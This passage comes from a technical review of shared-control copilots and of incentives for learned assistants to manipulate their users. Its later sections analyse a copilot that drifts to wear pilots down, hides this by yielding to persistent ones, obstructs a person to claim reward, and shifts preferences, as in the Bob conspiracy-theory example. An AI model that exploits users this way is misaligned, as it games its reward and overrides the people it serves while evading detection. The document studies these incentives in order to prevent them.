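
Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, turned the objective around. Their copilot maximises reward, including the reward for reaching the goal, subject to a limit on how often it intervenes. Any executed action that differs from the pilot's counts as an intervention. They tried three versions:

- The *budget* method allows a fixed number of interventions per game. Once the copilot has used them up, the pilot's actions always go through, and the copilot pays a penalty for trying to intervene.
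- The *penalty* method subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for every intervention.
- The *penalty-adapting* method adjusts λ automatically to approach a chosen intervention rate. If the chosen rate is 10%, each intervention raises λ nine times as much as each step without one lowers it, so λ holds steady when the copilot intervenes on one step in ten.

In the two-pad game, a penalty for overriding the pilot can protect the minority who want the right pad. When 90% of pilots want the left pad, flying left after a press to the right succeeds 69% of the time, while obeying the press succeeds 31% of the time. Overriding therefore gains 0.38, and any larger penalty makes obeying the better choice. But a penalty of 0.5 would also stop the copilot from overriding the pilot to prevent a crash that has a 40% chance of happening.

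Tan and colleagues tested the methods with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros. The penalty method usually needed the fewest interventions to reach a given reward, and in Mario it came close to the best possible reward while intervening on 21% of steps. The budget method did very badly with the slow pilot, whose long flights used up the budget.

The researchers say that a user who sets the adaptive method to 10% wants to lose control no more than 10% of the time, but their results don't support treating the setting as a guarantee. The copilot tended to intervene often at any setting because it did so whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't serve users who want very few interventions.

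A deeper problem with counting interventions is that it treats them all alike. A hundred small thruster adjustments may leave the pilot's plan intact, while one intervention as the pilot chooses a landing pad can defeat it. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* similarly argues that interventions aren't bad in themselves, so only unnecessary ones should be penalized.

### Intervening only when every goal benefits

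IDA is an attempt to identify the necessary interventions. It starts with an expert program that can see the goal and has learned action values for the task. At each step, the system compares the copilot's action a_c with the pilot's action a_p under every goal g the pilot might have:

A = average over all g of sign[Q(s, a_c | g) − Q(s, a_p | g)]

The sign is 1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if worse. The copilot intervenes only if A = 1, meaning its action is better for every goal. If a craft is about to flip over, righting it helps wherever the pilot wants to land. If the pilot flies left, the copilot can't turn the craft right, because that would be worse for someone who wants the left pad.

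The copilot's own actions come from *diffusion*, a method that Yoneda and colleagues brought to shared control in 2023. The system adds random noise to the pilot's command, then removes noise with a network trained on an expert's actions without information about the expert's goals. The result is a compromise between the pilot's command and something an expert might do, and adding more noise moves it closer to the expert's behavior.

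The diffusion copilot can override even an expert pilot when it is used without IDA's rule for when to act. In a simulated task with a two-jointed arm, an expert hit 18.8 targets per minute alone and none with the copilot, perhaps because the copilot could not tell from the pilot's actions exactly where the target was. With IDA's rule added, the expert still hit 18.8, and an error-prone pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

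In Lunar Lander, the error-prone pilot succeeded on 21% of flights alone, 75% with the diffusion copilot and 83% with IDA. The slow pilot's rates were 61%, 92% and 100%. Tan and colleagues' penalty method reached 58% with the error-prone pilot and 76% with the slow one. Its copilot used a simpler kind of network, but IDA's rule still reached 83% and 96% with a copilot of that kind.

Eight people then played 90 rounds under each condition without knowing which was which.

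| How the flight ended | Person alone | Diffusion copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

With the diffusion copilot, 28% of flights ended safely without getting the person to the flags. IDA almost eliminated these outcomes but raised the crash rate by about five percentage points. Participants also felt more in control with IDA than with the diffusion copilot. Among these designs, this is the best evidence that a copilot can help substantially without taking over the choice of destination, though it comes from eight people and a game with nine possible landing sites.

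### What IDA guarantees

The researchers guarantee that the pilot and copilot together do at least as well as the pilot alone if the pilot is nearly optimal, and at least as well as the copilot alone if the pilot is very poor.

The first is convincing when the pilot's goal is on the list and the action values are accurate. If the pilot's action is the best one for their own goal, the copilot's can't be better for every goal, so it never intervenes. For pilots in between, the paper proves a weaker bound:

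J(IDA) ≥ J(pilot) − m R (γ / (1 − γ))² D

J is the expected total reward, m is a weighted rate of intervention, R is the range of the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ. With γ = 0.99, the squared term is 9,801, but the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 100R. The bound is therefore uninformative once m × D exceeds about 0.01. It has to allow for such large losses because the action values are based on an expert flying the rest of the way, but the pilot does the flying.

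The second guarantee is wrong as stated. Its proof assumes that whenever the copilot doesn't intervene, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's. But the copilot also doesn't intervene when its own action is better for most goals and worse for one. In the two-pad game, a pilot who has the controls backwards always flies to the wrong pad. Flying to either pad is the best action for someone who wants that pad, so IDA never intervenes and this pilot never succeeds. A copilot that ignored the pilot and always flew left would succeed half the time.

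IDA can also intervene when it shouldn't if the pilot's goal isn't on the list. Suppose a pilot wants to hover midway between the two pads and photograph the ground. The craft can reach either pad in 15 steps if it starts down now, or in 17 if it hovers for two more steps first. With a discount factor of 0.99, descending is worth 0.86 for either pad and hovering is worth 0.84. The copilot brings the craft down because descending is better for both goals on the list, and the rule applies no matter how small the difference is.

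Designers can broaden the list of possible goals. In the arm task, the team replaced the true targets with positions that the arm might reach next. The error-prone pilot still improved, from 1.6 to 2.9 targets per minute, but the expert's rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0. A longer list also gives the copilot fewer chances to help, because it is blocked if its action is worse for even one goal.

### Blending commands with a pretrained robot policy

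The systems described so far need a copilot trained on the task. Some systems from 2026 start instead from *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can generate plausible movements for the task before the person touches the controls, but it is hard to decide what the robot should do when the person's inputs conflict with those movements.

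*SAPS* compares three arbitration rules for combining the two movement commands. In all three, the pretrained policy has full control when the person isn't moving the stick. When the person does move it, *takeover* gives them full control of the arm's movement, and *equal blending* averages the two commands. The third rule gives the policy a share that depends on the angle θ between the commands:

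α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

The policy's share is 99.8% when both commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposed, so a person can regain control by pushing directly against the robot.

Fourteen people tried two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also tried two tasks with a real arm. These were the success rates:

| Control | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
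| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, equal blending was no better than working alone, probably because one task required people to keep pushing against the policy, which cancelled half of their effort. The angle rule avoids that problem but can fail when the person and the policy partly disagree. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right, blending the two commands can drive the arm into it.

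The team also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience controlling robots. In simulation, the assisted modes raised his success rate by 8.3% and reduced his time by 16.9%. With the real arm, assistance made him 15.5% faster, and he was equally successful. Despite these results, he preferred direct control in both settings, and he found it less work with the real arm.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task by phase instead. The person says what they want, and the pretrained policy moves the arm towards the object. When a camera on the wrist indicates that contact is near and the policy is about to open or close the gripper, the system gives the person control of the gripper. The person can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

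During these interventions, the system treats the person's command as a noisy measurement of the action they intend, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the policy's distribution of plausible actions. Suppose movement is possible in only one direction, the policy's proposals centre on 0 with a variance of 1, and the person commands 1. If the designers assume that the command has a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.8. If they assume a variance of 4, the estimate is 0.2, much closer to the policy's proposals than to the command.

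The assumed noise therefore determines how much control the person has. This helps when a shaky hand gives roughly the right command, but it also pulls a precise, deliberate command towards the policy's typical actions when the person wants something unusual. Song and colleagues report a test in which people had to rearrange objects to match a picture the robot had not seen. People using the copilot had significantly more success than the policy alone and significantly less workload than with direct control.

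### Rewarding the copilot for the person's influence

Another group of designs gives the copilot a positive reason to leave choices open. *Empowerment* measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max I(actions over the next T steps; state after T steps | s)

I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When each action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in one room has none.

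In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient, to an assistant's ordinary reward. They first tested the idea in a grid where a simulated person couldn't move heavy blocks but an assistant could. With blocks on all four sides of the person, an assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two always succeeded if the true goal was on the list, and succeeded 55% of the time if it wasn't. It failed when it put a block on the true goal, because the person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant when its list included the true goal.

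Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is flying, so for Lunar Lander the team instead simulated 10 random action sequences from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. The copilot received this measure as a bonus in addition to the usual reward for landing at the flags, and it kept the pilot's last 20 inputs in memory. Twenty people succeeded on 33% of flights with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the empowerment bonus.

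The bonus's coefficient had to be small because, when it was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, sometimes preventing landing altogether. The bonus falls when the pilot lands as intended, since a craft on the ground can no longer reach the many places it could reach from the air. Even at the chosen setting, participants' average agreement that the copilot "often overrode useful controls" was 4.5 out of 7. It was 5.35 without the bonus, but the difference could be due to chance.

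*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, which considers what the person actually tends to do instead of everything they could do. Its method, ESR, repeats three steps:

1. Record the person and the assistant acting together.
2. Train networks to recognise which future states followed which moments, once with knowledge of the person's action and once without it.
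3. Reward the assistant according to how much knowing the person's action improves the prediction, and update its policy.

The reward is an estimate of

log P(future state | s, a_h) − log P(future state | s)

In the two-pad game, rewarding empowerment gives the copilot a reason to follow key presses even when ignoring them would earn more task reward. If 90% of pilots want the left pad, a copilot that always lands there earns 0 bits because the presses have no effect, while one that obeys each press earns 0.83 bits on average. But, as with Reddy and colleagues' information score, the copilot would earn the same by always flying to the pad the pilot didn't choose, because empowerment rewards the pilot's influence over the outcome whether or not the pilot gets the pad they want.

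The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person acts roughly sensibly, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption doesn't hold for real pilots, nearly all of whom want to land in a few places.

ESR's tests used simulated people. In grids with more blocks it did much better than AvE, which did worse there than an assistant acting at random. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, the scores were:

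| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The researchers acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason. The hovering lander is a smaller example of the same conflict. Many goals involve giving up options, so designers need another signal, such as a reward for landing, to determine when the copilot should let the person commit.

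### When other people are present

Empowering one person can also take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes, and trained the assistant only to help the user. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

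| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so repeatedly as the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the bystander's movements added noise to the assistant's estimate of the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

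Some of these cases are less troubling than they look from the percentages. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant sometimes moves such a box by accident, so the trained one looks harmful by comparison, but the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed routes, whereas people might adapt to the assistant.

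As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Designers also have to choose how much weight to give each person, and the assistant needs information about what actions every bystander can take.

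## Why a reward-maximising policy may shape the person

A copilot that is rewarded when pilots get what they want can earn more reward by shifting them from wishes that are hard to satisfy to easier ones. It can therefore serve some pilots badly even if it infers exactly what every pilot wants.

In the two-pad game, suppose the copilot now reads intent perfectly and half of all pilots want each pad. The left pad lies among rocks, so only 60% of flights there end in a safe landing, compared with 95% at the right pad. After each flight the pilot presses a button for success or failure, and this rating is the copilot's only reward. A copilot that takes everyone to the pad they want earns an average of

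0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

Another copilot drifts to the right on every flight. Pilots who want the left pad push against the drift for a while, but 80% of them eventually settle for the right pad and rate a safe landing there as a success. The other 20% rate every flight a failure. Once the pilots have settled, this copilot earns

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.855

Nobody lands on the left any more, so this copilot lands pilots where they originally wanted on only 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 of flights. It exploits the pilots, because its reward is 0.08 higher than the honest copilot's while its success rate by their original wishes is 0.3 lower.

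Drifting increases the copilot's reward only if enough of the left-wanting pilots settle. If a share x of them settle, the drifting copilot earns 0.475 + 0.475x, which reaches the break-even reward of 0.775 when x = 0.632. This share is the left pad's success rate, 0.6, divided by 0.95, so it falls as the left pad gets harder. If only 30% of left landings succeeded, the copilot would gain once 32% of the left-wanting pilots settled.

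A more flexible copilot could drift right at first and then take anyone who keeps resisting to the left pad. If switching late doesn't reduce its reward, it receives 0.95 for each left-wanting pilot who settles for the right pad and 0.6 for each who doesn't, so it gains if anyone settles. If 80% settle, its average reward across all pilots is 0.915. This behaviour would also be harder to detect, because the pilots most likely to complain get what they want.

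The incentive to shape the pilot disappears if the reward depends on what the pilot originally wanted. If pilots name their pad before take-off and a program checks the landing against it, drifting earns 0.475 and trying to reach the named pad earns 0.775, regardless of how many pilots would settle for another pad.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the copilot's actions change what pilots later do, want or report. Their control inputs clearly can change, as when people in the bubble game pressed keys at random once the program steered alone. The evidence about wishes is less direct. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A study participant told to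 land between the flags will probably keep trying to land there, but someone with a slight preference between two parking spaces might come to prefer the other one. The pilot's wishes don't have to change, though, because a pilot who still wants the left pad but is tired of pushing and presses the success button gives the copilot the same reward as one who has changed their mind.

The reward also has to depend on whatever has changed. In Lunar Lander the program scores the landing using the flags' actual position, so a copilot can't raise its score by making the pilot want to land somewhere else. It can still gain by changing the pilot's key presses, because these affect the landing. In the drone study an experimenter judged the camera's direction, so the copilot could not have gained from a tired pilot becoming more lenient.

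Training rewards the copilot for shaping the person only if it counts ratings far enough into the future. Suppose someone who wants the left pad rates the first three flights to the right as failures, then accepts the right pad from then on. Over n flights, drifting earns 0.95 × (n − 3) and honest service earns 0.6 × n, so drifting earns more only from the ninth flight. If training treats each flight as a separate episode, the copilot gets no credit for ratings on later flights. Much of shared control works this way, so this is a strong objection to the argument there. The objection is weaker when pilots give in during a single flight.

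Finally, a policy can learn to shape a person only if the real or simulated person it trains with reacts to what it does. Most of the copilots in this field learn mainly with simulated pilots, and a copilot can steer a fixed simulated pilot only through the reactions its programmers gave it. Reddy and colleagues' signalling pilot chooses a thruster by comparing the craft's position with the landing site. A copilot can change the pilot's next key press by moving the craft, but it can't change which site the pilot is steering towards. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise trained their Minecraft assistants with a fixed model of the person, whose goal never changed during a game.

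Programmers could add a rule that some share of simulated pilots settle after enough drifting. If always-right drifting were the only alternative to honest service, a good learning algorithm would drift with the share set at 70% but not at 60%. This experiment would show that the algorithm can find a weakness in the simulated pilots that raises its reward, but it wouldn't show whether people have that weakness.

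Training with people brings in reactions that nobody planned, but it usually supplies little data. Distinguishing an average reward of 0.855 from one of 0.775 with reasonable confidence takes about 190 flights of each kind, all made after pilots have had time to settle. The twelve participants in the main lander study made a total of 360 flights with the copilot. A popular app could collect that many ratings in minutes, so lack of data is a much stronger reason to doubt that a policy will learn to shape people in small shared-control studies than in large commercial services.

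### Incentives that a short horizon only hides

If reward is counted only until each landing, drifting still brings a gain, but the learning algorithm doesn't detect it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender whose choices affect who visits the site and what they like. It calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*, and a change to the training method can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

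To test this, they adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Their program plays every round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner with a discount factor of 0 counts only the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperation resembles the copilot's drift because both give up reward now to have an easier partner later.

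Ordinary learners with a discount factor of 0 almost never cooperated, but large populations often did when Krueger and his co-authors added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its current reward. But learners that happened to cooperate also tended to have cooperated in the round before, so they scored better and were copied.

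Q-learning, the method behind the lander copilot, sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating in roughly 80–90% of rounds. It mostly repeated its last move, so cooperation usually earned 0 and defection usually earned −0.5. This could hide the immediate advantage of defecting.

A team could make the same mistake in shared control by training twenty copilots on single flights and keeping those with the best ratings at the end of the month. No copilot's training would count reward from later flights, but the selection would favour any that had worn their pilots down.

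Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that when one learner gives up reward now, a different learner gets the later benefit. With copilots, this would mean giving each one a new pilot for every flight. The method brought cooperation close to its normal level in the small tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender.

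### Reward for the assistant's own actions

A small change to the reward can also give an assistant a reason to obstruct the person. In the Minecraft game, the person and the assistant normally share the reward for every correct block, but one attempt to make PPO work rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from taking actions so that it can take them itself.

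Suppose the person would place 60 correct blocks in the time available and the assistant would place 40. By standing in the person's way, the assistant could cut the person's total to 10 and raise its own to 70. The shared reward would fall from 100 to 80, so an assistant trained on it would learn to stay out of the way. But the reward for the assistant's own actions would rise from 40 to 70.

This incentive doesn't depend on the person changing their mind. Training with a frozen simulation doesn't protect against it, because a simulated builder with a fixed goal still can't place a block in a spot it can't reach. In the experiments, the assistant that received this reward built too little for competition over blocks to matter much, but a more capable assistant would have more opportunity to take over the person's work.

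The alignment part of the ARAS robot arm's reward could also encourage the copilot to influence the pilot. The copilot is scored on matching the pilot's commands, and it could raise that score either by following them or by getting the pilot to command whatever the robot was going to do.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

Designers can look for such openings before they train anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams*, which have a node for the system's decision, one or more nodes for its reward, and further nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. With a success button as the reward, a diagram of the two-pad game would include these two paths:

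- copilot's flying → landing → rating
- copilot's flying → pilot's wish at the end of the flight → rating

They say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if its reward would change when its decision acted on X separately from everything else. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. The drifting copilot earns 0.855. If it flew the same way but the pilots' wishes were what they would have been with an honest copilot, it would earn 0.475. The remaining 0.38 comes from the change in the pilots' wishes.

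In the diagram, a control incentive over X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a system can't gain from changing a variable that has no path to its reward, and that it also needs some way to affect that variable.

Breaking either half removes the incentive. A recommender that earns reward for clicks may gain by stirring up its users, because emotional users could be easier to predict. Everitt and his co-authors suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. For a copilot, checking each landing against the pad named before take-off also removes the incentive. But the separate model has to represent the original person. If designers fit it to ratings from pilots who have already settled for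 the right pad, it will predict a success whenever a pilot who wanted the left pad lands on the right one, and drifting will again earn reward.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The path through the pilot's wish exists whether 10% or 90% of pilots would settle, although constant drifting increases the copilot's reward only if 90% would. To draw the diagram, designers also need to know which variables affect which. The definition of a control incentive leaves out side effects, so a copilot could change its pilots' wishes on every flight without having a control incentive over them.

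### Leaving the pilot's wish out of the calculation

Tying the reward to what a pilot wanted at take-off can be too rigid. If the drone pilot leaves the herd to stay with an injured animal, a copilot rewarded only for following the herd earns nothing by helping.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more flexible remedy. They divide the state into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part Z, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action could easily damage. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then scores each action a by the reward it would have earned if Z had developed as it would after some default action ā:

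score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

If Z is the pilot's wish, the calculation assumes that pilots who want the left pad will keep wanting it while the copilot drifts right. Under that assumption, drifting scores 0.475 and honest service scores 0.775.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A learner with the path-specific objective assumes that the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short path, because it starts each decision from the person's current position. Similarly, a copilot with this objective would follow the drone pilot to the injured animal once the pilot's wish had changed.

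The result depends on which default designers choose. They can simulate how a person's wishes would develop under a policy they trust, assume a typical rate of change, or assume that the wishes stay the same. Simulating a trusted policy is the most principled option, but it requires a good model of how people change. When effects unfold over many steps, experiments alone can't provide the necessary estimates, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

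A copilot with no incentive to change a pilot's wishes may still change them. An honest copilot fails on 40% of flights to the left pad, and after a few failures some pilots may give up on that pad. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they claim safety for their method only where the state is stable. Proving stability is an open problem. In their simulated recommender, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

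### Which version of the person should judge?

A pilot who has come to prefer the right pad may be happy with the copilot that drifted there. Calling the drift exploitation gives the pilot's earlier preference priority over the later one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a model that makes this choice between preferences explicit.

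Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a *cognitive state* θ to the ordinary state s. It covers anything in the person that affects how they judge an action, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both kinds of state, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so a person can score the same action differently as their cognitive state changes.

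In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values them at 100 and being left alone at −100. No policy is best by both his original and his changed values, so the authors call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of leaving him alone earn 30.

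The paper defines a policy as influencing the person if it changes the probabilities of how θ develops, compared with a policy that does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition is broader than Everitt and his co-authors' because it includes side effects.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define in shared control. Without a copilot, many pilots crash, and a pilot who has crashed five times on the way to the left pad may well start choosing the right pad. Compared with having no copilot, a copilot that makes left landings possible influences pilots by keeping them interested in the left pad.

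### How far ahead the system should look

Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent a system from influencing people, but others have found examples in which a system that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

Training over longer series of flights lets a copilot learn more kinds of influence. If it takes ten flights to wear a pilot down, a copilot trained on series of five can't learn that doing so increases reward.

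A longer horizon also gives a policy more time to make up the reward it loses while influencing the person. The paper proves this for a simple class of problems in which a single action can permanently switch the person from one cognitive state to another. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the switch than under the best policy that avoids it, influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon. In the two-pad game, a settled pilot gives an average rating of 0.95, and one who still wants the left pad gives 0.6. Over enough flights, this difference makes up for however many bad flights it takes to make a pilot settle permanently.

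But a longer horizon can also reveal harms that a short one hides. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users less willing to trust the next recommendation, so it scores well only if later effects are left out. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A copilot that does all the flying could have a similar problem if it impressed pilots on the first day but left them unable to give useful commands a week later.

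These effects pull in different directions, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence.

### Eight answers and their costs

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. Besides the example of Bob, they use one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could push him into becoming one, but he would then hate the life.

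| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a one-step horizon, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
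| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Still pushes Derek, and gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the development of their views unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
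| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the designers' choice, and can still push people away from the chosen version |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Optimising real-time reward and optimising initial reward can lead a robot to interfere with a person in opposite ways in the same task. The paper's example is a hypothetical variant of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person likes delivering plates but not onions, and comes to like whichever they deliver more often. A finished dish needs three onions and one plate, so someone who likes delivering onions gets more enjoyment from each dish. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts delivering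 onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the person away from the onions, because they may start to like delivering them and deliver fewer plates.

The strictest objective, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, would reject the drifting copilot. As long as pilots flying alone sometimes reach the left pad, a copilot that never lands there is worse than no copilot by the standards of someone who wants that pad. But the same test could also reject honest advice. Suppose left-wanting pilots reach the left pad on 30% of flights when they fly alone. The copilot tells them the true success rates, 80% of them switch to the right pad, and it flies the rest to the left pad with a 60% success rate. Only 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of these pilots' flights now end on the left pad. The copilot fails the test if the designers treat a desire for the left pad as basic, but may pass if the pilots wanted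 a safe landing somewhere all along. The authors think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but they note that current methods for learning people's preferences tend to mix the two.

Kanwal and Tran argue that this objective would probably lead to inaction in most real situations. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it. In their sketch, a system maximises its estimate of the person's wellbeing under constraints. These include limits on how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs, how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and longer-term values, and how dissatisfied the person may be in hindsight.

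The hindsight constraint would do little to stop the drifting copilot if pilots who settled for the right pad were now content with it. The limit on shifting preferences would then have to stop the drift, and designers would have to decide how large a shift to allow. A limit strict enough to do this could also hinder a good teacher.

### Telling influence from exploitation

Ratings and probabilities alone aren't enough to determine whether influence is acceptable. Carroll and his co-authors show this with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her, she has more energy and wants the nudges. Her example has the same ratings and probabilities as Bob's, yet many people would approve of what happens to Diana and object to what happens to Bob, so they must be relying on something the model leaves out.

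*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, says influence can be acceptable if it helps users towards their own goals, the robot is open about it, and users know enough to refuse and are free to do so. It describes manipulation as replacing the user's considered interests with the objectives of the system or its designers. These criteria can be applied to three copilots that all change their pilots' behaviour.

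In the original two-pad game, a copilot could get a clearer signal by hovering between the pads until the pilot had pressed three times, which would raise its success rate from 0.8 to 0.896. An influence diagram would show a control incentive over the pilot's key presses, because better presses lead to better landings. But this isn't exploitation, because the pilot wants the same pad as before and reaches it more often. It would be exploitation if the copilot required three presses for the left pad and only one for the right, and pilots started choosing the right to avoid the effort.

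Designers also have to choose carefully which variables to protect. If they treated the key presses in this case as delicate, the copilot would lose a useful incentive to ask for clarification.

Suppose a copilot gives less help on flights to the rocky left pad so that pilots can practise. A pilot's success rate there falls from 0.6 to 0.4 for ten flights, then rises to 0.9. On average, the pilot makes two fewer successful landings during the practice and needs seven more flights to make up the loss. This probably benefits someone who plans to fly for months, but someone who makes only twelve flights ends up with 1.4 fewer successful landings than they would have had without the practice.

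A copilot trained on average results over a hundred flights would teach both pilots. The short-term pilot would lose more than they gain from this, and it becomes exploitation if the copilot sacrifices that pilot's landings to raise its own long-run score. Telling pilots about the trade-off and letting them decline would avoid most of the problem. Some pilots may come to enjoy difficult landings and choose the left pad more often. This change in what they want can be good for them if they agreed to the lessons and can still choose the right pad whenever they like.

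The drifting copilot makes steering for the left pad take so much effort that pilots give up, and its reward rises because they stop asking for something difficult. This fails all of the criteria for acceptable influence. The drift doesn't help the pilot reach the left pad, the copilot gives no reason for it, and the pilot can refuse only by continuing to push.

The drifting copilot's records could look much like those of a copilot that openly warned pilots about the rocks, because with either one, most people who once wanted the left pad would land on the right and press the success button. One visible difference is that pilots who insist on the left pad after a warning still get a flight there, with a 60% chance of landing, while the drifting copilot takes them to the right every time.

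The more flexible copilot, which gives in to persistent pilots, would erase even that difference. Designers could expose it by removing the drift for a few flights without telling anyone. Pilots who had only grown tired of pushing would go back to the left pad, while others might stay on the right because they had learned to like it. To find out how many pilots' preferences the drift had changed, designers would need to record what pilots wanted before their first flight and compare these pilots with similar ones who had flown with a copilot without the drift.

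## What learned agents have done to the people they work with

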